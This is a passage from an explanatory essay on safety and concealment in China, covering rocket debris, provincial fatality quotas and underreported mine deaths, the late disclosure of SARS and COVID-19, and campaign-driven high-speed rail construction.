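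Reusable rockets could do more, because their first stages can land at a chosen spot instead of falling on a village. Two attempts to recover a first stage failed in December 2025. On July 10, 2026, a ship-borne net caught the first stage of a Long March 10B, and on August 19 the private company LandSpace landed its Zhuque-3 in Gansu province, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). Both rockets are new, however, and older ones still fly many of China's missions.

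Even when a rocket's first stage is recovered, its upper stage can still fall near people. On October 19, 2026, a worker on an Indonesian palm oil plantation found a metal plate up to nine metres long, about three kilometres from his company's housing. Indonesia's research agency attributed it to another LandSpace rocket, the Zhuque-2E, launched five days earlier. "Fortunately, all the workers had already gone home," the worker said in The Straits Times' *Near miss* (2026). David (2026) adds in *China Rocket Debris* that a large metal object found in a Minnesota cornfield five days before the Indonesian find might have come from an earlier Zhuque-2E. Investigators were still examining both objects.

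The tracking company LeoLabs found that China abandons more rocket bodies in orbit each year, and many will stay there for decades or centuries (Breaking Defense, 2026). Launch warnings are also not fully dependable. The first Long March 12B apparently took off in June without any notice to aircraft or ships (Cameron, 2026).

### Cost, design and the space station

Rocket failures became rare after 1996, yet boosters were still landing beside houses almost 30 years later. Closed-loop failure review does little to prevent this, because it starts with a fault, and a booster that lands inside its drop zone has done what its designers expected. Villagers have also never had the leverage that satellite insurers had.

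The space station timetable explains little about why stages fall on or near people. China launched the three main modules between April 2021 and October 2022, and redesigning the Long March 5B between those flights would probably have delayed them. That may be why nobody fixed the rocket's uncontrolled reentries after 2020, but this is only an inference from the dates, and no known order or memoir supports it. The rocket's design predates the launch schedule, and its first core fell uncontrolled before assembly of the station began. Stages were also falling on inland villages decades earlier, on flights that were not tied to any special date.

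Cost and design better explain why the stages still fall on or near people. A rocket without an upper stage is simpler, while a controlled descent needs spare fuel and usually an engine that can restart. Moving every launch to the coast would mean giving up working inland facilities. American officials also gave cost as their reason for waivers.

China has since changed the Long March 5B. Behind the Black's *China completes eighth launch of its Guowang internet satellite constellation* describes a version whose core shuts down early and never reaches orbit, while an upper stage carries the payload the rest of the way. The rocket probably needed an upper stage anyway, because internet satellites fly higher than the space station, though concern for people on the ground may also have played a part. Chinese officials have talked of adding more modules to the station, and the choice of rocket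 for those flights would be better evidence of how much the risk to bystanders now affects decisions.

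## Do fatality quotas prevent deaths or hide them?

In 2004 the Chinese government, which had long set officials targets for steel and grain, gave each province fatality quotas, yearly ceilings on accidental deaths that count in officials' evaluations. Recorded deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. False reporting very probably accounts for some of that fall, but the improvement in coal mining, the most notorious industry, is too large to be mostly false.

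### How the ceilings work

In January 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered safety targets for every level of government, aiming to match the safety record of other middle-income countries by 2020. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) describes the system that followed.

A State Council commission and the State Administration of Work Safety (SAWS), the national regulator, set the ceilings for each province. For 2004 they aimed to cut deaths nationwide by 2.5 percent. Coal mining, construction, railways, farming and several other industries each had a separate ceiling, as did accidents that killed at least three people and those that killed at least ten. Ceilings for fires and road traffic covered the general public as well as workers, and there was also a ceiling for total deaths. Provinces reported their deaths every quarter, and the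 *People's Daily* printed the figures beside the ceilings.

The planners made some allowance for differences between regions and industries, but the numbers were exact and left local leaders little room to bargain. Each province divided its ceilings among its cities. Exceeding a ceiling could block the promotion of provincial officials, and some provinces extended this threat to city officials through "no safety, no promotion" rules. Guangdong adopted the first such rule in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had one by June 2015.

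Officials can stay under a ceiling by preventing deaths or by keeping them out of the count. A road death counted only if the victim died within seven days of the accident, so officials close to their ceiling had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. Officials also had some discretion over which workplace deaths to count. In 2007 the State Administration of Work Safety had to issue a note explaining that deaths at unlicensed firms counted, but the note had no legal force.

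### The break at the ceiling

Fisman and Wang collected provincial figures for 2005 to 2012 in eight categories and divided each year-end death count by its quota, so a ratio of 1 means that deaths exactly equaled the quota. They found many ratios just below 1 and very few just above it. For all accidental deaths together, a drop this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. They estimated the drop at 2.72. If that is a difference in logarithms, as is usual for this test, results just above the quota were about one-fifteenth as common as results just below it.

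An invented example shows why this is suspicious. Suppose 100 provinces each have a ceiling of 100 deaths. Luck plays a large part in accidents, so the true counts should spread smoothly above and below the ceiling. Suppose also that 24 provinces finish slightly over, and their officials leave out just enough deaths to report exactly 100.

| Deaths in the year | Provinces by true count | Provinces by reported count |
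|---|---|---|
| 86–90 | 12 | 12 |
| 91–95 | 18 | 18 |
| 96–100 | 20 | 44 |
| 101–105 | 20 | 5 |
| 106–110 | 18 | 9 |
| 111–115 | 12 | 12 |

A researcher sees only the last column. The drop from 44 provinces to 5 at 100 deaths is hard to attribute to chance, because reaching 100 deaths doesn't make roads and mines safer.

The break is much weaker evidence of how many deaths officials hid. In the example they hid about 120 out of 10,000, or a little over 1 percent. If every province left out a third of its deaths every year, and SAWS based the ceilings on those false figures, there would be no break and the method would miss the hidden deaths. Real safety efforts could also produce a break, for instance if officials near their ceiling shut the most dangerous mines until New Year.

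Two other results make false reporting the more likely explanation. At the end of September, most categories showed no break at three-quarters of the yearly ceiling, so the bunching appeared only in the final quarter. The exception was coal, which already showed a smaller break. The year-end break was also smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to conceal. But officials also have less control over whether such accidents happen, which makes this second result weaker evidence of false reporting. Fisman and Wang conclude that manipulation very likely played a significant role, but they cannot rule out that safety also improved.

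Total underreporting was probably far larger than in the example. China's official workplace death rate in 2005 was 1.8 per 100,000 inhabitants, almost the same as in the United States, which is hard to believe of a much poorer country. The quotas had only just begun, so they are unlikely to have caused all of the underreporting.

Nobody outside the government can repeat the test on recent years because SAWS stopped publishing the figures at the end of 2011. The economists obtained the 2012 totals only by requesting them. SAWS did not collect the provinces' figures for the third quarter of 2012 because of that year's Communist Party congress.

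### City officials and next year's ceiling

The 2017 paper's summary reports larger declines in deaths in provinces where city officials also had safety incentives, but the main test behind this claim measured only whether a province exceeded its ceilings. Among the 15 provinces that adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules during the period, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about 10 percentage points, from 19 percent. This drop was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard. Fisman and Wang found no significant effect when they used the ratio of deaths to the ceiling instead.

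Among results under the ceiling, those from provinces with and without the rules looked almost identical. This pattern would appear if officials worked harder only when they were at risk of exceeding the ceiling. It would also appear if city and provincial officials had come to share an interest in reporting the same false number, and the economists suggest that the rules may have made such collusion easier. Provinces that met their economic growth targets also tended to stay under their death ceilings. Well-run provinces may manage both, or officials who adjust one figure may be willing to adjust the other.

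Because ceilings were based on past results, officials who had an unusually safe year might also have wanted to report extra deaths to avoid a harsher target the next year. A province that reported 10 percent more deaths one year typically got a ceiling about 5 percent higher the next. Fisman and Wang looked for such overreporting in the one category with figures going back to 1993, which covers industry, commerce and mining other than coal. It would have made very large falls in deaths rarer after 2004, but they were just as common as before, so Fisman and Wang found no evidence that officials inflated the figures.

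### Politically connected companies

Fisman and Wang's earlier paper, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), examined worker deaths at listed companies between 2008 and 2013. It counted a company as connected if any of its top executives had held a high-level government post. Connected companies had two to three times as many deaths per employee as others. The pattern also held within individual companies as connected executives came and went, which makes it less likely that the gap exists only because such executives work in more dangerous businesses.

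The connections seem to have worked by keeping inspectors away. Just under 5 percent of comparable unconnected companies had a publicly reported major safety audit, while no connected company had one. A fatal accident appears to have ended the protection. Over the next 30 trading days, connected companies' shares fell by as much as 9 percent relative to those of unconnected companies that also had deaths. The connected companies' extra profits disappeared within a year, and they became less likely to employ connected executives.

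Death rates were lower after provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, mainly at companies run by former senior officials. Fisman and Wang explain this with a model in which inspecting such a company is risky for an inspector's career, so it is safer to leave the company alone. But if a death there would block the inspector's promotion, leaving the company alone may become riskier than inspecting it.

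Provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so the economists treat this result as suggestive. Connected companies may also be good at hiding deaths, although the economists found little sign that differences in reporting explained their main result. After the rules took effect, connected companies paid fewer pollution fines, as if officials were compensating them for the safety rules. This points to real enforcement, because companies would have needed little compensation if the rules had changed only the paperwork.

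### Coal mines during political meetings

Each province holds its "two sessions", the main local meetings of its legislative bodies, every year. In *The impact of political cycle*, Nie, Jiang and Wang (2013) used monthly provincial data from 2000 to 2010 and found that coal mine accidents and deaths both fell significantly during these meetings. The effect was stronger in provinces with more media exposure, and where the vice governor responsible for safety might get another term.

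Nie and colleagues conclude that local governments achieved this by restricting production, not by making the mines safer. The effect of a political date on safety is fairly well documented in this case, and it protected miners for a few weeks. It also shows that local governments could stop dangerous work when they wanted to. The economists argue that these governments prioritized growth at other times.

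This somewhat supports the innocent explanation of the break at the ceiling, since a province could close its mines in December for the same reason. But nearly 80 percent of deaths under the quotas were road deaths, which officials could not prevent by closing the roads.

### How much of the fall is real?

Coal mining became safer before the quotas could have had any effect. According to the political scientist Shaoguang Wang, in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006), there were 5.86 deaths per million tons of coal in 2000, 4.17 in 2003 and 3.08 in 2004. Even the last rate meant about 5,900 deaths in a year, compared with 28 in American coal mines. (His text gives 3,639 Chinese deaths, but that appears to be the number of accidents.)

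Much of the early improvement probably came from closing small mines. In the 1980s the central government had encouraged almost anyone to dig for coal, and by 1991 townships, villages and individuals ran more than 100,000 mines. Many lacked basic ventilation, and their workers were mostly poor farmers with little training. County and township governments were supposed to regulate these mines but often depended on them for taxes, and some officials secretly sat on their boards. Between 1997 and 2001 the central government closed more than 50,000 of these mines.

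Closing small mines could lower the national death rate even if no mine became safer. In the mid-1990s small mines produced about half of China's coal, and over the decade they accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths, which implies three times as many deaths per ton as in state mines. If their share of output fell from a half to a fifth, the national death rate would fall by roughly 30 percent. Shaoguang Wang also gives a tenfold gap in death rates, which would make the fall almost 50 percent. Owners of small mines were especially likely to conceal deaths, often with help from local officials. Closing their mines therefore prevented many deaths that would never have appeared in the statistics, and the true improvement may have been larger than the recorded one.

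Better equipment and supervision helped as well. In the late 1990s state mines were supposed to spend 840 million yuan a year on ventilation and on preventing gas explosions and similar hazards, but they spent less than half. From 2004 the central government made coal companies set money aside for safety. It had also given safety enforcement to SAWS in 2001, so that the ministries responsible for raising output no longer policed themselves.

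The historian Tim Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, is almost certain that the official figures reflect a real and remarkable improvement. He attributes the fall in deaths partly to economic development, changes in the labour market and the industry's better finances, but considers state policy central to its speed and extent.

A rough calculation supports him. Shanxi, one of the largest coal provinces, produced 1.3 billion tons in 2025 with some 800,000 mine workers. At the 2003 rate of deaths per ton, about 5,400 of them would die every year, or one in 150. Officials could hardly hide that many deaths from the miners' towns. The calculation exaggerates how much safer the job has become, because machines now dig much more coal per worker, so deaths per ton would have fallen even if the job had stayed as dangerous.

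The 45 percent fall in all accidental deaths is much less certain, because most of those deaths happened on the roads and public health researchers have questioned China's road figures. A 2011 article in *The Lancet*, which Fisman and Wang cite, argued that misreporting had worsened since 2004. Small amounts of cheating can also accumulate, because a false report lowers the next year's ceiling and so increases the pressure on officials. If they had hidden an extra 2 percent of deaths each year from 2005 to 2012, that alone would have reduced reported deaths by about 13 percent.

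The quotas probably prevented some deaths, particularly at companies that inspectors had been afraid to visit. But nobody has separated their effect from the effects of the closures, the safety funds and the new regulator, which all came within a few years of one another.

### Hidden deaths and a major explosion

In 2015 the work-safety minister, Yang Dongliang, said the authorities were aiming for no coal-mine deaths at all (China Daily, 2015). A target of zero may encourage mines to take every death seriously, but it also makes a single death a failure, which gives officials more reason to hide it. The quotas were still in force when Fisman and Wang wrote in 2017. The central government abolished SAWS the following year, and it is unclear whether the quotas survive in their original form. Yang and Krul (2022) still warned that official mining figures may be unreliable because of deliberate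 concealment.

In October 2026, a court in Shanxi sentenced 41 people over accidents at a group of iron mines, according to China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026). The mines had 48 accidents between 2006 and 2022, which killed 54 people. Members of the contracted teams failed to report several of the accidents, which delayed the rescues. Most of the accidents must have killed only one person each, so they would have fallen outside the category for accidents with three or more deaths, where the break at the ceiling was smallest.

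The court convicted seven people of failing to report accidents. It sentenced one of the mines' two main investors to seven years for his responsibility for the accidents and 11 for bribing officials, and combined these into a 16-year term. The case also shows that counts of mine closures can mislead. In 2011, during a national campaign to consolidate mining, the investors merged their mines under a single licence but kept running them separately.

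In the other case, officials falsified the time of an accident. Five people died on May 31, 2026, when a slope collapsed at an illegal phosphate dig in Huize county, in the southwestern province of Yunnan. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) reports that the heads of two county departments agreed to change the time of the collapse from 2:30 a.m. to 4:30 a.m., although the police had received an emergency call at 2:58. They may have wanted a late report to look prompt. A deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year without finding any illegal mining. City investigators uncovered the change within five months and published it, so higher authorities sometimes expose this kind of lie.

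On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi killed 82 workers, the deadliest mine accident in China in more than a decade. Explosions that large are hard to hide, so the long period without a deadlier one is some evidence of progress.

The authorities began a blanket inspection and investigated officials at several levels. One was the county's party chief, who had inspected the mine a few months earlier (Zhang, 2026, *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures*). Another was a deputy head of the province's emergency management department (Liang, 2026, *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*). In July the party's disciplinary commission announced an investigation of Hu Haijun, Shanxi's top mine-safety official (ABC News, 2026, *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after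 deadly gas explosion*). Its notice gave no details, so it is unclear whether his suspected offences were related to the explosion.

Pressure for output had been rising again before the disaster, as the government pushed coal production to record levels after power shortages. Mining Weekly's *China shifts approach to fatal coal mining accidents to ensure supply security* reported in 2023 that mines with high safety grades could now keep operating after accidents that might once have closed them. The report relied on what executives of the coal company Shenhua had told investors, and nobody has shown that the policy affected Liushenyu. The national mine regulator had put Liushenyu on its list of disaster-prone mines in 2024, and the mine was still open when the explosion happened two years later.

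## Why were SARS and COVID-19 disclosed late?

Hiding an infection can be more dangerous than leaving a mining death out of a report, because the patient goes on infecting people who have no reason to take precautions, and many may die. Chinese officials withheld news of SARS in 2003, and the government then built a reporting system to prevent a repeat. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals and local officials did not use the system until the outbreak was public.

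### SARS and the 2003 congress

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, first appeared in Foshan, Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002. It infected more than 5,300 people in China and killed 349. A political history of the outbreak in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) suggests that health workers initially responded quite well. They noticed the strange disease by mid-December, and on January 2, 2003, experts concluded that a virus caused it. But the main investigation report, finished on January 27, went to the provincial health bureau marked "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, where most staff had left for Chinese New Year.

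Under the state secrets rules, an outbreak was secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it authorised, announced it. A doctor who warned the public before then risked prosecution. On February 8, people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began texting one another about a "deadly flu", and three days later provincial officials admitted to 305 cases. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* counts 87 days between the first SARS case and the first public notice. On February 23 the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage again, and the blackout continued in the weeks before the March session of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, which was to mark the start of a new government.

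Beijing's first known SARS patient entered a military hospital on March 2, 2003. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon from that hospital, later said that military medical staff heard about the danger in early March but had orders not to publicise it, in case the news interfered with the National People's Congress. This is one man's testimony, but it is the most direct evidence from either epidemic that a political date kept people quiet.

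On April 3 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said that Beijing had seen 12 cases and three deaths. Jiang wrote to two television stations accusing him of lying, but neither followed up. He then gave a signed statement to Time (2003), which reported that one Beijing hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. According to the Hoover Institution, a vice minister, Ma Xiaowei, raised the city's total to 22 on April 9 and added, "Today, the numbers I report are correct." The same day, Jiang said he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals.

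The ministry may not have known the real number. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures until mid-April, and the city government hid the scale of the outbreak from both the party leadership and the public. The epidemiologist Zeng Guang recalled in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that experts had the true total for Guangdong but not for Beijing. On April 2, the cabinet declared SARS "under effective control", relying on a ministry briefing.

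On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee warned officials against covering up cases. Three days later the government dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and Time's *How Bad Is It* reported that the city's case count rose from 37 to 339 in a day. By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials, and by mid-August China had no known cases left.

### A direct line to Beijing

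Disease reports in China used to travel slowly even when everyone was honest. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* reports that until the mid-1980s, counties mailed monthly totals up through the city and province, which took 30 to 40 days. Computers later sped up parts of this process, but the figures still passed through every level. From 2004, hospitals could enter each patient into an online system that the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing could read immediately. In the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy head of the centre, says the system cost 730 million yuan.

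The system worked for bird flu in 2013, and in 2019 Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said that there would never be another SARS incident. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online drill about a feverish traveller arriving from abroad. That November, China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases.

Doctors could report plague and bird flu by name, but they had to report a new disease as "pneumonia of unknown etiology" (cause). *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology, China* found that they consistently underused this category. In 2016, researchers checked 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections at two hospitals for *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*. Of these, 335 met the definition, but doctors had reported none of them. The most common reason doctors gave, cited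 by 76 percent, was that they didn't know the system existed.

The reform also left the lines of authority mostly unchanged. Local disease control centres answered to the health commission of their own city or province, and China CDC could not give them orders.

### Wuhan, from December 27 to January 20

By December 27, 2019, doctors at several Wuhan hospitals had reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centres, and a Guangzhou laboratory had found a new coronavirus in one patient's sample. *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), adapted from a book by the political scientist Dali Yang, records that another hospital reported seven cases on December 29. Three of the patients were from one family with no known connection to the Huanan Seafood Market, which investigators soon took to be the source.

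On December 30, Wuhan's health commission ordered hospitals to report their cases to it and keep quiet about them. The notices leaked. Dali Yang recounts in Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020) that Gao saw them in group chats that evening and telephoned Wuhan, where he learned that cases were well above the reporting threshold. A team from Beijing arrived the next day, and the city announced 27 cases. China CDC later counted 104 cases in December, including 15 deaths.

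Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, had also warned colleagues on December 30 about patients who seemed to have SARS. The health commission and his hospital reprimanded him within hours, and the police later made him sign a promise not to spread rumors. On January 1 the police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers," and state television broadcast the news the next day. Li caught the virus and died in February.

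The official case definition then hid most of the spread. A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that from January 3 Wuhan counted patients only if they had been to the market or had close contact with a patient who had. Suppose 50 people caught the virus at the market and every patient infected two more. Even if investigators traced every contact, they could count only the first 50 patients and the 100 they infected. The next 200 patients and the 400 after them wouldn't qualify, so the official total would stop at 150 when the true total was 750. The city had closed the market on January 1, so a flat count also looked like proof that the closure had worked.

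In December the hospitals had bypassed the reporting system by telling local officials about their patients instead of entering the cases. In January the officials controlled who could enter cases. On January 3 a district official told Wuhan Central Hospital to report cases of this "special contagious disease" only after superiors had notified it. On January 9 another hospital entered two cases anyway. The system confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared, and it is unclear who removed them.

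Internal bulletins obtained by the Associated Press show that China CDC registered no new cases between January 5 and 17 (*China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*, FOX 13 Seattle). On January 11, Wuhan authorities said they had found no newly infected patients since January 3. Two days later Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan, which made the leaders in Beijing take the danger more seriously. Ma Xiaowei, the vice minister who had vouched for the SARS figures in 2003, now ran the National Health Commission. In a confidential teleconference on January 14, he told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. A memo of the meeting contained instructions for them to prepare for a pandemic.

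On January 15, China CDC secretly moved to its highest emergency level, and the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. In the six days after the teleconference, Wuhan hosted a public banquet for tens of thousands of people, and by expert estimates more than 3,000 people caught the virus. On the evening of January 20, Zhong Nanshan, a doctor known for his work on SARS, announced on state television that the virus spread between people and had infected 14 medical staff.

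### Did the political meetings cause the silence?

Wuhan and then Hubei province held their annual legislative and advisory meetings from January 6 to 17. Qian Gang of the China Media Project counted 148 pages of coverage of the meetings in four local newspapers but found no discussion of the outbreak, although dozens of delegates worked in medicine.

The meetings overlap almost exactly with the days on which China CDC registered no new cases. Wuhan announced four new cases on January 18, the day after the provincial meeting closed, then 17 and then 136. The timing suggests that officials held back cases during the meetings, but the jump could also have come from changes in testing, because Beijing sent out test kits and loosened the criteria for confirming cases after the January 14 teleconference. The secrecy had also begun a week before the first meeting. Hubei's leaders still attended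 a New Year gala on January 21, after the meetings had ended and the danger was public, so complacency probably played a part too.

No published order required Wuhan's officials to hide cases because of the political meetings. Dali Yang argues in an interview, Peaple's *Dali Yang* (2024), that none was needed because officials understood that this was a time for good news. He is probably right, but an unwritten understanding is very hard to prove. In *Wuhan*, a review of Yang's book, Cheng (2026) writes more firmly that a desire for stability before politically sensitive meetings drove local officials to suppress information.

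The leaked documents do not show why Beijing's leaders stayed silent for six days in 2020. Ma stressed social stability at the teleconference, and the national congress was due in March. Daniel Mattingly, a Yale political scientist, told the Associated Press his guess was that the leaders wanted to see what happened first. There is testimony that political meetings influenced disclosure in 2003, but their influence in 2020 is only inferred.

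### Concealment, secrecy and honest error

Some of the people who misjudged the outbreak in January 2020 had understandable reasons. SARS had come from animals, most of the first known patients had links to a market, and bird flu outbreaks had usually died out. It was also flu season, and some leading experts feared that a broader case definition would leave them with too many people to test. Zeng Guang, who had struggled to get honest figures in 2003, visited Wuhan on January 9, where local officials told him that the illness was mild and that none of the hundreds of close contacts had fallen sick.

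Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, pointed out that a false alarm can damage health officials' credibility. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, thought the government was doing the right things in private and did not consider the wait until January 20 unreasonable. Michael Swaine also judges that the central authorities generally followed their crisis procedures, except in the initial reporting.

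Uncertainty is a good reason not to announce an epidemic, but it doesn't justify stopping the count of patients, punishing doctors, or telling the public that the risk was low a day after telling officials to prepare for a pandemic. To learn whether the virus spread between people, officials needed to look at patients who had never been near the market, but they excluded those patients.

The low reporting rate in the 2016 pilot is a better defence of the hospitals, but it applies mainly to early and mid-December. By the end of the month, Wuhan's doctors had recognised the problem and reported it through other channels. From January 3, at least one hospital was waiting for permission.

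Local concealment best explains why Beijing lacked good information until mid-January, although the Associated Press could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. Central secrecy best explains the last six days of delay, but it had begun by January 1, when an official of the National Health Commission told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any test results. Wuhan's mayor blamed his poor disclosure on the need for approval from above. His explanation was self-serving, but it had some basis in the rules. The Regulatory Review notes that the system relied more on national experts than on localities for authoritative announcements.

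Late disclosure left health workers among the people most exposed to infection. They made up nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 SARS cases by the end of February 2003, and Wuhan had confirmed 1,103 COVID-19 infections among health workers by February 11, 2020.

### What earlier action might have achieved

Wuhan's lockdown began on January 23, the first step toward what became the zero-COVID campaign. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated how much an earlier start would have helped. Their model divided the people of 340 Chinese cities into those who could catch the virus, were incubating it, were infectious, or had recovered or died. It used smartphone location data to simulate travel between cities. The researchers then simulated starting the whole response earlier, including travel bans, isolation of patients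 and social distancing.

| Start of the response | Reduction in cases | Middle half of simulations | Cities affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual date | – | – | 308 |
| One week earlier | 66% | 50–82% | 192 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | 81–90% | 130 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | 93–97% | 61 |

The numbers follow from exponential growth, with cases roughly tripling every week. If starting one week earlier leaves 34 percent of the cases, starting two weeks earlier should leave about 12 percent (0.34 × 0.34) and three weeks earlier about 4 percent, close to the model's 14 and 5 percent.

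The researchers based their transmission assumptions on early studies of Wuhan and did not fit the model to reported case counts. A referee insisted in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the result applies only to the first wave, unless the restrictions are permanent. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, an appraisal with the same title as the paper, adds that in the model, patients infect no one after detection, and that it may considerably underestimate the size of the epidemic. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China*, also found that delay set back containment, by about 2.4 days (range roughly 1 to 4) for each day a city waited to start social distancing.

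The 95 percent figure is the largest but the least realistic. It assumes action on January 2, three weeks before the lockdown, when Wuhan had announced 27 cases. Hardly any government would have shut a city of more than 10 million people over so few. The 66 percent figure is a fairer measure of the final delay's effect, because it assumes action on January 16, one week before the lockdown and two days after Ma's teleconference. Even that figure assumes the full set of restrictions, and a public warning alone would probably have achieved less. But Dali Yang argues that the mere mention of a SARS-like virus would have persuaded people to take precautions, because they remembered 2003.

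### A faster channel for unwelcome news

China disclosed COVID-19 faster than SARS. The dismissals and the corrected Beijing count came 155 days after the first known SARS case, while Zhong's broadcast came 43 days after the first officially recorded onset of COVID-19. But COVID-19 spread so easily that 43 days was still far too long. The online reporting system contributed little to the improvement, since officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak from leaked documents in a group chat.

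The system's designers had removed the delay of passing reports through each level of government, but doctors still worked for hospitals that answered to local officials. Cheng credits Dali Yang with showing that institutional norms, not technical faults, blocked the reports. These norms included evaluations that penalise officials for bad events. Staying silent was also easier than falsifying a mailed return had been, because a hospital only had to enter nothing. The rules left little to decide about plague or bird flu, but reporting an unknown pneumonia required someone to judge that it mattered, and that person's superiors could discourage the judgement without openly breaking a rule.

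*How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*, a 2024 legal study, describes another obstacle, which is that superiors may think local officials who report an uncertain threat are trying to pass responsibility upward. The study welcomes a draft law with a unified mechanism for monitoring and sharing information. That could help, but it is another improvement to the official reporting channel, and in both epidemics the people who broke the silence mostly stood outside the chain of command or went around it: a retired surgeon, anonymous leakers, and experts from Guangdong and Hong Kong. Any new law would be better judged by how a hospital is treated if it reports a suspected outbreak just before a party congress and turns out to be wrong.

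## How does the rhythm of political campaigns affect safety?

After Beijing admitted that COVID-19 was spreading between people, officials who had kept quiet about cases had to search for every one. Such reversals are typical of campaign-style governance. Campaigns have sped up some dangerous projects and shut down others.

### Why leaders use campaigns

In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, the Stanford sociologist Xueguang Zhou argues that campaigns make up for the weaknesses of a very large bureaucracy. Local officials know more than their superiors and often have reasons to hide problems, so leaders at the top of a long chain of command lose control of what happens at the bottom. A campaign temporarily suspends the usual rules, cuts across departments and threatens harsh penalties to focus everyone on one goal.

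Zhou's main example is a sorcery scare of 1768, taken from the historian Philip Kuhn. Rumours spread that strangers were stealing people's souls. Local officials rightly judged the cases harmless but struggled to decide whether to report them, because they might seem to be raising a false alarm if they did and covering something up if they didn't. The emperor suspected the officials of hiding a rebellion and ordered a hunt for its leaders, and the officials set aside their own judgement and joined in. By November it was clear that there was no rebellion, and the emperor called off the hunt and punished a few senior officials as scapegoats.

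In Zhou's account, officials are easy to mobilise because their careers depend more on their superiors' opinion than on formal rules. Strong formal rules let a civil servant resist an improper order. Without that protection, officials are cautious in normal times and overzealous once they know what the leader wants. This is a problem for safety because most safety procedures are routines, and an engineer who insists on finishing a test is relying on the kind of rule that a campaign suspends.

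Campaigns subside because they use a lot of resources and are hard to control. Some officials use them to settle scores, and others overdo whatever the leader seems to want. The emperor complained that when he was lenient in one or two cases, all his officials would "scurry to be lenient". Zhou adds that frequent campaigns become less effective as the bureaucracy gets used to them. Campaigns also need favourable publicity, and the China Media Project considers information control crucial to this style of rule, so a safety warning during a campaign is especially unwelcome.

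### Campaigns that protect people

The best argument for campaigns as a safety tool is that routine enforcement often fails when inspectors depend on a company or fear its connections. A campaign can override those ties and stop work immediately, as local governments did when they cut coal production during the provinces' annual political meetings.

The miners were safer only until the meetings ended. The mass closure of small coal mines around 2000 probably did more lasting good, because miners cannot die working in a mine that stays shut. But some changes exist only on paper, such as the merger of the Shanxi iron mines during a consolidation campaign. There is little direct evidence on how long safety gains last, but these cases suggest that for gains to last, a campaign has to leave behind something that prevents accidents after it ends, such as a closed mine or an independent regulator.

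### Liu Zhijun's railways

In 2003 the railways minister, Liu Zhijun, took charge of a plan for about 12,000 kilometres of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world had combined. Osnos (2012), in *Boss Rail*, describes crews working in shifts around the clock for a minister known as Great Leap Liu. "To achieve a great leap," Liu liked to say, "a generation must be sacrificed." He also had an economic reason to hurry, because he expected land, labour and materials to become more expensive. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government gave his ministry 1.5 trillion yuan from its 4 trillion yuan stimulus package, according to Lu, Shen and Zhu, in *End of the high-speed myth?*

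The ministry regulated itself. When Zhao Jian, a professor at a transport university in Beijing, publicly objected to the pace of construction, Liu summoned him and advised him to keep quiet. The university's president then told him the same. Zhao refused, but nobody acted on his concerns.

The line between Beijing and Shanghai had the clearest political deadline. It was due to open in 2012, but early in 2011 Liu announced that it would open that June, according to Shine's *High-speed rail linking Beijing, Shanghai opens in June*. In February the party removed him over bribery allegations. AFP's *China accelerates key high speed rail launch* (2011) reported that in April his successors limited trains nationwide to 300 km/h to make journeys safer. But they kept the early opening date. The line opened on June 30, and Railway Gazette described the ceremony as part of events for the Communist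 Party's 90th anniversary.

Delays and power failures followed in the first weeks. A manager in the ministry told Osnos that high-speed rail staff had been warned that further delays would affect their bonuses.

### The collision near Wenzhou

The crash happened on July 23, 2011, on another line, near the city of Wenzhou. Railways commonly detect trains with track circuits. A weak current runs through the rails of each section, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, which marks the section as occupied. Signalling engineers normally design such equipment to show red if anything breaks.

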